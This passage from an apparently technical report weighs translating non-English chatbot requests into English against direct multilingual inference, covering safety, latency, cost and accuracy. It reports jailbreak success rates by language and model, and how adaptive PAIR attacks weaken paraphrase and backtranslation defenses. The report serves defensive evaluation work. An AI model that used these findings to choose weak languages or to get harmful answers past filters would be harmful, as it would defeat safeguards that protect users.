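The logic jailbreak reversed the pattern for all four open models and left GPT-4o about equally vulnerable in both groups of languages. Under the rules jailbreak, English was the less safe language for both Qwen models and the smaller Llama, but the safer one for the other three models. Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer under plain requests and more vulnerable to jailbreaks. That conclusion fits the logic results better than the rules results.

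The researchers' explanation is that models are more proficient in English and so follow unusual prompts better, while their safety training doesn't cover such prompts. A model with weak Telugu may fail to work out the request in a logical expression. Some of the low rates could also reflect useless answers, since the researchers didn't count invalid answers as harmful.

Translating every request into English could therefore help a jailbreak succeed. Qwen2.5-7B gives a harmful answer to the logic jailbreak 19% of the time in Telugu and 80% of the time in English. The jailbreak would still have to work after being translated, which Atil and colleagues didn't test. A translator would probably leave logical symbols unchanged, but it might alter text tuned to one model.

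But an attacker who knows that English works best can already write in English, and the router would send that request past the translator, so the pipeline adds little danger from such an attacker. It also keeps attackers from looking for a language in which the model is easier to jailbreak. With the rules jailbreak, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 82.0% of requests in Bengali and 15.0% in English. For Sonnet 4, the rate was 47.5% in Swahili and zero in English. If the translations were accurate, full English routing would close those gaps. It would do almost nothing for the Qwen models, because the rules jailbreak works on them nearly every time in English.

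The reversal in Grok matters mainly for people who ask a harmful question in their own language without trying to defeat a safeguard. If the developer's pipeline translates their questions into English, they would receive the less safe English behavior.

English may not be the safest language to translate into. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate for plain HarmBench requests was 6.9% in Spanish and 7.2% in English, and on AdvBench it was 0.6% and 1.1%. Most of the difference comes from Llama-3.1-70B, whose HarmBench rate was 4.0% in Spanish and 13.5% in English. With other models, Spanish was not safer than English under some jailbreaks, and Atil and colleagues found no language that was safest for every model and every prompt type.

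### Answers that are safe by accident

A low rate of harmful answers in the user's language can come from misunderstanding. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced copyrighted song lyrics on request in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. The Yoruba result would have looked better on a safety test, so the paper leaves those requests out of its results.

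*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) separates answers that are "safe by design" from those that are "safe by accident". An answer is safe by design if the model recognizes the danger and refuses, discourages the user or discusses the risks. It is safe by accident if the model misreads the question, asks what the user means when the meaning is clear, or produces nonsense.

The test pairs a short question with a photograph so that only the combination is dangerous. An example is a question about whether to drink something, shown with a picture of bleach. Native speakers translated the questions into ten languages and labeled the answers of two models. The table shows the results for one of them, a small open model called MiniCPM-2.6, on 200 questions in four of the languages. The last column gives the harmful share of the answers that remain after leaving out the accidental cases.

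| Language | Harmful | Safe by accident | Safe by design | Harmful, leaving out accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% | 3% |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 12.5% | 85.0% | 3% |
| Arabic | 3.0% | 82.0% | 15.0% | 17% |
| Hindi | 36.5% | 56.0% | 7.5% | 83% |

MiniCPM-2.6 gave harmful answers equally often in Arabic and English, but for different reasons. It usually recognized the danger in English, whereas in Arabic it usually didn't understand the question. When it did understand an Arabic question, it was about five times as likely to give a harmful answer. Across the ten non-English languages, an average of 47.8% of its answers were safe by accident. Röttger and colleagues warn that a more capable version of such a model could be less safe.

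A good translation has a similar effect to an increase in capability, because the model now receives a question it can understand. Let u be the share of harmful requests that the model understands in the user's language, and h the rate of harmful answers among those. The model's rate without translation is then u × h, if we assume that misunderstood requests never lead to harm. With perfect translation, the rate becomes the model's ordinary English rate, E. Translation improves safety only if:

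**E < u × h**

For MiniCPM-2.6 in Hindi, u is 44% and h is 83%, so the rate of harmful answers, u × h, is 36.5%. A perfect translator would lower it to 3.0%. In Arabic, the rate is already 3.0%, so translation wouldn't change it. Translation would still replace most of the confusion with deliberate refusals, and it would make the chatbot more useful to Arabic speakers with harmless questions. Translation is most dangerous for a model that understands little in the user's language and refuses little in English. The four smallest models in the web-page study by Nawal and colleagues fit that description.

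Accidental safety is a smaller concern with more capable models. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the translated questions in any language, and 7.0% of its answers were accidentally safe in English, the same as the average across the other languages. Röttger and colleagues tested both models in August 2024, and none of their ten languages is low-resource, so these figures may not hold for Zulu or Javanese today. But the audit of Grok found few signs of incomprehension in low-resource languages, which suggests that translating requests into English would raise Grok's rate of harmful answers for some reason other than better comprehension.

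Some evidence for accidental safety is weaker than it appears. Attack success in Xhosa and Zulu rose by about 12 percentage points when native speakers replaced Google Translate, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to better translation. But the native speakers could also adapt to the model's replies, and success rose by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed. Skilled conversation may therefore explain much of the increase in Xhosa and Zulu.

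Misunderstanding a request doesn't always make the answer safer. Native speakers who reviewed MultiJail for Zhang and colleagues found noticeable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. In the Bengali version of a question about stealing a car, the key verb had become "warm". The models' answers to it counted as safe only 43% of the time, a much lower rate than for the Bengali requests as a whole. In another Bengali request, illegal drugs had become medicine. If translation into English softened requests in the same way, it could raise D in the earlier formula, the harmful rate for distorted requests. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a request was to refuse in one language than in another, so such cases matter more as outliers than as a general trend.

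### Two defenses with similar names

In early 2024, researchers proposed two defenses whose names suggest that they translate prompts before the model answers them. Both are meant to stop jailbreaks written in English, not to close the safety gap between languages.

In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) translated an English prompt through several other languages and then back into English. Repeated translation is meant to replace careful, evasive wording with common words, making the harmful purpose easier for the model to recognize. In their example, "driving while under the influence" became "drunk driving". After a round trip through three languages, the prompts were 6–7% shorter and contained almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words.

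The researchers tested the method on prompts from PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another model complies. On Vicuna, an open model of the time, translating the prompts into one random language and back cut the attack success rate from 98% to 52%. Translating them through three languages from outside the Indo-European family, to which English belongs, and back cut it to 26%. The method also damaged harmless requests. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 357 after they were translated through three languages and back.

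A translate-first pipeline might disrupt some jailbreaks in the same way, but probably less, because it translates a Swahili request only once, while even a round trip through one language translates the text twice. It doesn't translate English jailbreaks at all unless the developer sends English text on a round trip too. Yung and colleagues left non-English attacks to future work, so their figures don't predict how well one-way translation would protect against them.

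*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Another model reads the answer and guesses what request could have produced it, and the chatbot then receives the guessed request. If the chatbot refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer. An attacker can disguise a request as a story or a game, but a harmful answer tends to reveal what the attacker wanted. Despite its name, this defense doesn't use a second language, and it is unrelated to the back-translation step in a pipeline, which translates an English answer into the user's language.

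On 50 AdvBench requests disguised by PAIR, Vicuna-13B resisted 8% of attacks without a defense and 94% with this one. The measure was lenient, because a GPT-4 judge rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and the researchers counted any score below 10 as a successful defense. When they let PAIR test its prompts against the defended model, Vicuna resisted only 56% of attacks.

In the same experiment, a simpler defense that has GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt weakened much more. It resisted 80% of the attacks that PAIR prepared without access to the defended model, but only 4% of those it prepared with access. Paraphrasing resembles round-trip translation, and Yung and colleagues didn't report a test in which the attacker could adapt to their defense. An attacker could also adapt to a translate-first service, so testing it with a fixed set of translated requests will overstate its protection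 against a persistent attacker.

Like full English routing, backtranslation depends mainly on the chatbot refusing a harmful request once a disguise, such as a role-play script or a low-resource language, is removed. Wang and colleagues note that their backtranslation defense may fail if the chatbot never learned to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. The non-reasoning Grok models gave harmful answers to more than a third of MultiJail's plain English requests, so neither method would be enough for them without a separate safety filter.

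## How much delay and money does translation add?

A dedicated translator can turn a short request into English in about a tenth of a second, so check-only translation need not slow a chatbot noticeably. Full English routing delays the answer more, because users see nothing until the pipeline has translated at least the first sentence into their language. It also costs more because it translates the answers, which are usually longer than the requests. Amazon's translation service would charge about $27,000 to translate a million requests and answers of moderate length. A small language model could translate them for a few hundred dollars, though more slowly.

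### Where the delay comes from

If each step waits for the one before it, the delay is a simple sum:

**Total delay = language detection + inward translation + safety check + generation + back-translation**

Inward translation is the time taken to turn the request into English, and generation is the time the chatbot takes to write its answer. Direct inference with a multilingual filter includes only the time for the safety check and generation.

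| Design | Terms in the sum | What can run at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Check-only translation | All except back-translation | The chatbot can start on the original request while the pipeline detects, translates and checks |
| Full English routing | All five | The chatbot can start on the English request while the filter checks it |
| English-thinking prompt | Generation, plus a safety check if there is a filter | The chatbot and the filter can both start at once |

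In check-only translation, the service can run detection, translation and checking while the chatbot prepares its reply. The user's wait for the first words is then the time those three steps take or the time the chatbot needs to start writing, whichever is longer. The service has to hold back the reply until the filter approves the request, and it pays for the text it discards when the filter blocks a request. This waste is small if the filter blocks few requests.

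With full English routing, the chatbot can't start until the prompt has been translated. Routing also interferes with streaming, which shows an answer word by word as the chatbot writes it. A translator can't usually work word by word, because languages order their words differently. Bengali, for example, usually puts the verb at the end of a sentence, so a translator may need most of the English sentence before it can write the Bengali one. The pipeline can translate each sentence as the chatbot finishes it, or wait for the whole answer to give the translator more context.

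The figures below are illustrative. They assume that detection takes 0.01 seconds, and that the safety check and each translation take 0.1 seconds apiece. The chatbot starts writing after half a second and takes another five seconds to write 375 tokens (words or word fragments), 25 of which are in the first sentence.

| Design | First words appear | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Check-only, one step at a time | 0.7 s | 5.7 s |
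| Check-only, chatbot starts at once | 0.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Full English routing, sentence by sentence | 1.0 s | 5.7 s |
| Full English routing, whole answer at once | 5.7 s | 5.7 s |

The designs finish at almost the same time, but full English routing shows the user nothing for more than five seconds. If the service also checks each complete answer before showing it, users wait until the end in every design, so most of this disadvantage disappears.

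### How long safety filters take

Zhao and colleagues timed 12 filters on a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The table gives the average time per text for ten of them across all the test sets.

| Filter | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 0.021 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.053 |
| BabelGuard-1.5B | 0.055 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.111 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.225 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.330 |
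| NVIDIA's CultureGuard filter | 0.400 |
| PolyGuard | 0.773 |
| BabelGuard-7B | 1.460 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 13.263 |

Model size explains only part of the differences in delay. The smallest Qwen3Guard has less than a tenth as many parameters as Llama Guard 3 8B but takes twice as long. The amount a filter writes probably matters more. BabelGuard-1.5B writes only "safe" or "unsafe", while BabelGuard-7B also lists the rules that the text breaks and explains its decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons at length before it answers and takes 13 seconds, which would hold up almost any conversation. X-Guard's safety model also writes an assessment, so it is probably one of the slower filters.

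A translator followed by a fast English filter can be quicker than a multilingual filter. If translation takes 0.1 seconds, translating a prompt and checking it with Llama Guard 3 8B would take about 0.2 seconds in total, compared with nearly 0.8 for PolyGuard on the original text. But BabelGuard-1.5B also checks the original text and takes only 0.055 seconds, so translation is no faster in the languages that BabelGuard handles well. All these times come from research software on one processor, and a commercial service might be much faster, or slower when busy.

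### How long translation takes

Google Cloud's *Translate text* gives a latency of about 100 milliseconds for Google's standard translation model, which Google describes as up to 20 times faster than Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older general-purpose language model. That implies a latency of up to 2 seconds for Flash. Google also offers a language model specialized for translation, which it describes as about three times faster than Flash, implying a latency of up to about 0.7 seconds.

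These are a vendor's figures for its own products, and Google doesn't give the length of the text, the languages or the hardware. A language model writes its translation one token at a time, so the delay depends heavily on length. At 75 tokens per second, a general model would need about a second to write a 75-token English version of a request. If the answer came to 750 tokens in Swahili, translating it back would take ten seconds, twice as long as the chatbot took to write it in English. Translating sentence by sentence would still show the first words early, but the translation would fall further behind the English answer as it went on.

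A developer can also have the chatbot itself translate the request. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) tested this approach, which they call self-translation, on seven open models. Each model translated a question into English and then answered the translation. The extra step made the method "substantially slower" than answering the question in its original language.

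Part of that slowness came from the set-up. The researchers used base models, which haven't learned to follow instructions, so each translation prompt had to include four worked examples. They also had the models translate each part of a question separately. They expect models that follow instructions to be more efficient, since these don't need examples and can translate and answer in one call. These models would still have to write out the translation.

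### Translating only when the model has misunderstood

If a model understands most requests in the original language, a developer could save time by translating only the rest. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested such a method, called selective translation, in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* They designed it to improve answers to mathematics and science questions, not to make models safer.

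The model, Qwen3-4B, first reasons about the question in its original language. A small detector then uses the model's activations at the end of that reasoning to predict whether the model misunderstood the question. If the detector predicts a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English, and Qwen starts again with the translation at the beginning of its reasoning. The researchers trained the detector on questions that Qwen got wrong on its own but right when given a good English translation.

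They tested the method in ten languages, including English, on school mathematics problems and on harder exam questions in science, mathematics and engineering.

| Measure | School maths, direct | School maths, selective | Exam questions, direct | Exam questions, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81.1% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Seconds per question | 2.45 | 3.30 | 9.27 | 13.1 |
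| Tokens read | 169 | 224 | 403 | 559 |
| Tokens written | 2,588 | 3,185 | 5,489 | 7,188 |

The method translated about a fifth of the questions in each test. Translating all of them gave somewhat higher scores, 89.4% and 76.5%. With a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, selective translation raised the school maths score only from 88.0% to 88.9% and made no real difference on the exam questions.

The detector took less than 0.01 seconds per question on an RTX 6000 Ada graphics processor. Selective translation still increased the total time by 35% in one test and 41% in the other, mainly because the model had to reason again about every flagged question. A single user would probably wait longer than the reported times. A rate of 2,588 tokens in 2.45 seconds is more than 1,000 tokens per second, which suggests that the processor worked on many questions at once and the researchers divided the total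 time among them.

Languages also vary widely around the average. In school maths, the method translated 3.7% of the German questions but 86.4% of the Swahili ones. A Swahili speaker would therefore usually wait for two rounds of reasoning, instead of the one needed if the question were translated at the start. Selective translation makes fewer calls to the translator, but in Swahili the extra reasoning costs far more than the skipped calls would have.

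The researchers reduced this problem by running the detector earlier. When it read only the first 2,048 tokens of the reasoning, the school maths score was 87.6%, almost as high as when it read all of it. A pipeline could then abandon a confused attempt early. For low-resource languages, translating every request would still be simpler.

As a safety measure, this detector would select the wrong requests for translation. A model that understands a harmful Swahili request well enough to answer it would pass the detector's test, and the request would go untranslated. Requests that the model misunderstood would be translated, which could turn an accidentally safe answer into a harmful one. A safety version would need a detector that predicts when the model or the filter is likely to miss the harm.

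### What a million requests cost

Suppose a service receives a million non-English requests of 300 characters each and writes a 1,500-character answer to each one. Check-only translation covers 300 million characters. Full English routing also translates the answers, which brings the total to 1.8 billion.

AWS's *Amazon Translate pricing* lists a standard rate of $15 per million characters, which comes to $4,500 for the requests and another $22,500 for the answers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists a standard rate of $20 per million, or $6,000 for the requests and $30,000 for the answers. Google's specialized language model costs the same if the translation is as long as the original, since it is priced at $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million characters of output.

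A general language model is far cheaper. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list from August 2026, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. The estimate below assumes four English characters per token, twice as many tokens for the same text in the user's language, and a 50-token instruction with each translation.

The estimate uses Amazon's safety filter price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, so each request counts as one unit and the filter costs $150 in every design.

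| Set-up | Translation | Request filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual filter, no translation | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| Check-only, Gemma 4 31B | $58 | $150 | $208 |
| Check-only, Amazon Translate | $4,500 | $150 | $4,650 |
| Check-only, Google's standard model | $6,000 | $150 | $6,150 |
| Full English routing, Gemma 4 31B | $418 | $150 | $568 |
| Full English routing, Amazon Translate | $27,000 | $150 | $27,150 |
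| Full English routing, Google's standard model | $36,000 | $150 | $36,150 |

Check-only translation with a dedicated translation service costs at least 30 times as much as a multilingual filter alone. With Gemma, it costs only about 40% more than the filter alone. The developer would have to test whether Gemma translates the users' languages well enough and whether it refuses to translate harmful text, as Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did. A model that costs more than Gemma can still be much cheaper than the dedicated services. At the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, check-only translation would cost about $143 and the translation for full English routing about $1,227, if the model translates without reasoning first.

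Check-only translation loses most of its price advantage if the filter also checks the chatbot's answers. The pipeline then has to translate those answers too, which raises its translation bill to about that of full English routing. A multilingual filter could check the same answers for another $300, because each answer counts as two text units.

The filter price is less certain for the multilingual option. Amazon announced the $0.15 rate in December 2024, six months before it split the product into two tiers, and the table assumes that both tiers cost the same. The Classic tier is enough for an English filter, but most other languages require the Standard tier. To use the Standard tier, customers must agree to let Amazon process their data in more than one AWS region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). Prices also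 vary by location. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for its separate European cloud lists the Classic tier at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units.

The translation estimates assume that a text has the same number of characters in both languages. This is roughly true of Swahili. A mathematics problem that Kang's team reproduces in both languages is about 7% longer in Swahili than in English. Another of their problems has less than half as many characters in Korean as in English, so Korean requests would cost less to translate than the table's estimate. Back-translation would cost the same for either language, because Amazon and Google's standard model charge for the input text, which is in English.

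A few billing rules also affect the total:

- Google includes language detection in the price of a translation but charges for a separate detection request. A pipeline that detects the language first and then translates could pay for the same text twice.
- Google charges for text that it leaves unchanged, so a service with many English-speaking users should filter out English requests before they reach the translator.
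- Amazon charges nothing when the source and target languages are the same. If the developer asks it to detect the language, however, it uses another Amazon service with its own prices, according to AWS's *Amazon Translate* (2025), the developer guide.
- Both companies offer volume discounts above a billion characters a month, so a service that handled all million conversations in one month might pay less for full English routing.

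Developers can spend less by translating only the languages their multilingual filter doesn't support. If those make up 5% of requests, check-only translation with Amazon's service costs $225 instead of $4,500. But the translator has to support those languages. Amazon's translator supports Amharic and Hausa, which its harmful-content filter doesn't, but neither product supports Zulu, Igbo or Yoruba. Google's specialized translation model supports Zulu and Igbo but not Yoruba, so a developer may need to combine vendors.

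### How English can save tokens

Chatbot developers usually pay by the token, and the same content takes more tokens in many languages than in English. Full English routing can therefore make the chatbot itself cheaper to run. Check-only translation and the English-thinking prompt don't have this advantage.

Let r be the number of tokens a text needs in the user's language divided by the number it needs in English. GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model, costs $2.20 per million tokens read and $13.20 per million written. If a request has 75 tokens in English and an answer has 375, a million conversations cost $5,115 in English and r times as much in the user's language. The saving is:

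**Saving from English = (r − 1) × $5,115**

If r is 2, using English saves $5,115 in chatbot costs. Translation with Gemma would cost $418, so full English routing would lower the total bill by about $4,700. With Amazon Translate, it would raise the bill by about $21,900, and r would have to exceed 6.3 for the token savings to cover the cost of translation. The savings are smaller with a cheaper chatbot. With GPT-5.6 Luna, at a tenth of Terra's price, they would be about $510, barely enough to cover the cost of translating with Gemma.

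The value of r depends on the language and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for a particular model. A developer can measure r by running the same text, such as MultiJail's requests, through the chatbot's tokenizer in each language. Routing wouldn't save tokens on reasoning that a model already does in English.

Fewer tokens also mean a faster answer. The earlier timing example assumed that the chatbot writes 375 tokens in every language. If the Swahili answer needs 750 tokens, the full answer takes about 10.5 seconds with check-only translation, but still about 5.7 seconds with full English routing and a fast dedicated translator. With full routing, Swahili speakers would wait half a second longer for the first words but could have the whole answer almost five seconds sooner.

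## Do models answer ordinary questions worse from an English translation?

Most chatbot users ask harmless questions, and under full English routing the chatbot answers those from a translation too. In widely used languages, translating the question now makes little difference to test scores, and sometimes lowers them. It still tends to raise scores in a few low-resource languages, such as Sinhala and Swahili. But much of that gain seems to come from giving the model English instructions, which doesn't require translating the question. Check-only translation avoids the issue because the chatbot always reads the original.

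### What the model gains and what it loses

A model trained mostly on English text may answer factual and reasoning questions better in English, but a translator can drop or change information before the prompt reaches the model.

Suppose a Spanish speaker asks a chatbot why this joke is funny: "¿Qué hace un pez? Nada." The first part means "What does a fish do?", and *nada* means both "nothing" and "it swims", so the translator has to choose one. If it chooses "nothing", the chatbot explains a joke about a lazy fish. If it chooses "it swims", the English contains no joke. Both translations are correct, but neither keeps the pun, so the chatbot can't explain it unless it infers that the joke was originally Spanish.

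Few questions depend on a pun, so the overall effect depends on how often translation changes the meaning and how much better the model is in English. Take a four-choice exam on which a model scores 85% in English, and assume that it can only guess, at 25%, when a translation has lost the meaning. If t is the share of questions that keep their meaning, translation helps when:

**t × 85% + (1 − t) × 25% > the score in the original language**

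If the model scores 84% in German, the translator has to preserve more than 98% of the questions. If it scores 75% in Swahili, preserving 84% is enough, and if it scores 45% in Yoruba, preserving 34% is enough. A poor translator can therefore raise a model's score in a language it handles badly, but even a good one can lower the score in a language the model handles well.

### Early results with self-translation

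*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) found that Google's PaLM-540B did about as well on problems in their original language as on English translations, as long as it reasoned step by step. This was true even for Bengali and Swahili, which made up less than 0.01% of its training text.

Smaller models did better when they first translated the questions into English themselves. In a 2023 study of this method, called self-translation, Etxaniz and colleagues tested four multilingual XGLM models with up to 7.5 billion parameters and three LLaMA models, trained mainly on English, with up to 30 billion. Two of the five tasks tested common sense. The other three were judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and solving school mathematics problems.

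Self-translation raised every model's average score, by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. LLaMA-30B gained the most, going from 43.1% to 46.6%. Guessing would average about 37% over the five tasks, so a gain of 3.5 points is large for a model that started only about 6 points above chance.

A separate translator, NLLB, helped more than self-translation, but the gap was smaller for larger models. Among the largest models, self-translation helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones, probably because these models translated low-resource languages badly. Most later studies found larger gains for low-resource languages.

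### A large test of direct inference

In *Breaking the Language Barrier*, Intrator, Halfon and colleagues (2024) tested whether Google's PaLM 2 still needed translation. They gave it prompts in the original language and in English translations from Google Translate, on six tests that together covered 108 languages. The larger version, PaLM2-L, did consistently better with the original prompts in 94 languages and with the translations in seven: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga.

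The table shows some of the results from Belebele, a reading test with four choices per question. PaLM2-S is the smaller version.

| Language | PaLM2-S, translated | PaLM2-S, direct | PaLM2-L, translated | PaLM2-L, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.1% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Swahili | 79.2% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 93.6% |
| Javanese | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.1% | 90.0% |
| Zulu | 64.1% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% |
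| Guarani | 66.3% | 55.2% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| Yoruba | 51.2% | 49.3% | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Lingala | 62.7% | 46.0% | 70.8% | 62.4% |
| Bambara | 44.6% | 32.1% | 50.8% | 40.2% |

Translation helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one in Zulu, Guarani and Yoruba. Whether to translate a language therefore depends on the model, so a developer who upgrades the chatbot should test again.

Belebele contains the same passages and questions in every language, so a perfect translator would have given PaLM2-L nearly the same English text each time. Yet PaLM2-L scored 94.0% on translations from German, 72.1% on translations from Zulu and 50.8% on translations from Bambara. Most of that difference must come from information that Google Translate lost. Translation still improved the Bambara score, but only because PaLM2-L could extract even less from the original text.

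An average over many languages can hide the ones in which translation makes answers worse. Intrator and colleagues reexamined earlier results for GPT-4 on two common-sense tests. Translation scored higher on average by less than one percentage point on each, but direct inference did better in 67% of the languages on one test and 70% on the other. A few languages with large gains had pulled the average up. Counting languages can also mislead, because it gives a tiny advantage the same weight as a large one, so a developer needs the results for each language.

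### Translating only part of the prompt

A developer doesn't have to translate everything or nothing. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, divided a prompt into four parts:

- The instruction tells the model what to do, such as "Answer the question from the article."
- The context is the material to work on, such as the article and the question.
- The examples, which are optional, show the model finished answers to similar tasks.
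- The output is the model's answer, which the instruction can request in either language.

Each part can be in English or in the user's language, which gives eight combinations without examples and 16 with them. Mondshine and colleagues call a mixture of languages selective pre-translation. They tested the combinations in 35 languages, with about 11 languages for each of four tasks: answering questions about a text, finding names in a text, summarizing news, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main results are for GPT-3.5-turbo.

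The best combination beat full translation in 92% of the languages tested and direct inference in 90%. The table shows some of the results, with each gain as a percentage of the lower score.

| Task and language | Best score (out of 1) | Gain over direct inference | Gain over full translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, German | 0.85 | 18% | 9% |
| Questions, Bengali | 0.68 | 44% | 423% |
| Questions, Telugu | 0.53 | 210% | 253% |
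| Questions, Malayalam | 0.49 | 104% | 600% |
| Sentence pairs, German | 0.64 | 19% | 8% |
| Sentence pairs, Hindi | 0.64 | 59% | 8% |
| Sentence pairs, Swahili | 0.73 | 58% | 28% |
| Sentence pairs, Turkish | 0.57 | 0% | 8% |

A 600% gain means that full translation scored only about 0.07 in Malayalam, but GPT-3.5 may have understood more of the translated questions than that score suggests. The correct answer was a phrase from the Malayalam text, and the researchers had to translate the model's English answer back into Malayalam, so a correct answer in different words would lose marks.

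The sentence-pair task avoids that problem because the answer is one of three fixed labels. On this task, GPT-3.5 did better with full translation than with direct inference in nine of the 11 languages, all except Greek and Turkish.

The reported gains from mixing languages are probably too high. The researchers picked the best of up to 24 combinations after seeing the scores. Each score came from only 250 examples, so chance could easily move it by three points, and the highest score will often be a lucky one. A developer who chose a combination in advance should expect a smaller gain.

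The language of the context mattered most. Prompts with the context in the original language tended to score higher on answering questions and finding names, especially in low-resource languages. These tasks require exact words from the text, which a translator may have changed. The context's language made almost no difference for summaries and sentence pairs.

When the researchers translated whole prompts for a question-answering test, better translations were weakly correlated with better answers (0.23, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). With the best mixed prompts, the correlation fell to 0.05. The researchers conclude that selective translation protects low-resource languages from bad translations. But a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in scores, so translation quality can't have been the main problem. Their translation quality scores were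 also nearly the same for high-resource languages (0.75) and low-resource ones (0.73).

For a safety pipeline, the best mixture for accuracy is awkward, because the chatbot would still read the user's untranslated text.

### Has the advantage of English narrowed?

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Both models are newer than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 but not among the strongest models of late 2026. The table shows their accuracy on Global-MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

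| Language | DeepSeek, original | DeepSeek, translated | Llama, original | Llama, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| Indonesian | 85.3% | 86.0% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 67.1% | 69.8% |
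| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% | 54.4% | 67.0% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |

The table leaves out Korean, where DeepSeek scored 36.1% without translation and 84.8% with it. A model that scores 72% in Sinhala is unlikely to be that bad at Korean, so the low figure probably comes from a fault in the test.

Translation made little difference to DeepSeek's scores in the first four languages and slightly lowered Llama's. On a harder exam, it lowered Llama's score more, from 65.4% to 58.7% in German and from 63.8% to 57.8% in Chinese. In Yoruba, it raised Llama's score on the same exam from 18.8% to 36.2%.

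However, the "original" and "translated" prompts also differed in their instructions. In the original condition, the researchers used Google Translate to put the instructions into the user's language too. In the translated condition, they told the model in English to translate the question and then solve it, so the model could still consult the original question.

Wu and colleagues also tried English instructions with an untranslated question. The average score over ten languages was 83.7%, compared with 84.0% when the model translated the question as well and 75.4% when everything was in the user's language. Nearly all of the improvement came with the English instructions. Translating the question added 1.9 points in Sinhala and 1.4 in Swahili, but lost 0.4 in Yoruba and 1.3 in Chinese. Many chatbots already have English instructions from their developers, so translating the user's question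 might add very little for them.

The same study found that translation helped DeepSeek most on the questions with the poorest translations. It gained 14.2 points on the worst-translated tenth, compared with about 9 over all the questions. Those questions came mostly from languages that DeepSeek handled badly without translation, which fits the formula above. DeepSeek also had access to the original questions, which may have limited the damage from poor translations. With a separate translator, the chatbot would have only the translation.

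When the model chose whether to translate each question, it averaged 82.8%, worse than if it had always translated.

Other evidence suggests that recent models depend less on English. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models each question ten times per language and calculated a transfer score, which measures how well a model's abilities carry over from one language to others. A score of 0.9 means that a model that always answers a question correctly in English answers it correctly about 90% of the time in the other languages.

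Between an older and a newer group of models, the median score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on school mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.93 on an academic exam in 28 languages besides English, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. In mathematics, the newer models improved noticeably in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. The grouping makes the newer models look better, because an algorithm moved recent models into the older group if they fitted its trend better. On the academic exam, it moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Dividing the models strictly by date still showed progress, but the progress isn't universal.

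Part of the measured gap between languages in mathematics came from flaws in the testing. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) corrected translation and scoring errors in MGSM, a widely used multilingual test of school mathematics, and the gap effectively disappeared for the strongest models. Harder tests might still reveal a gap, according to the paper.

Small models can still gain a lot from translation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) had two of them judge claims that fact-checkers had rejected. Translating Romanian claims into English raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 34.2% to 42.6%. But "refuted" was the correct verdict for every claim, so a model could also have scored higher just by rejecting more claims.

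### Why multiple-choice scores say little about open-ended answers

Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which suit translation unusually well because the options give the model clues about what the question means. If the Spanish joke came with four possible explanations and one mentioned a word with two meanings, a model could probably choose correctly even from the English version. A chatbot user provides no options. The model also has to produce only a letter, so the tests don't measure whether it can explain something clearly or include the right details.

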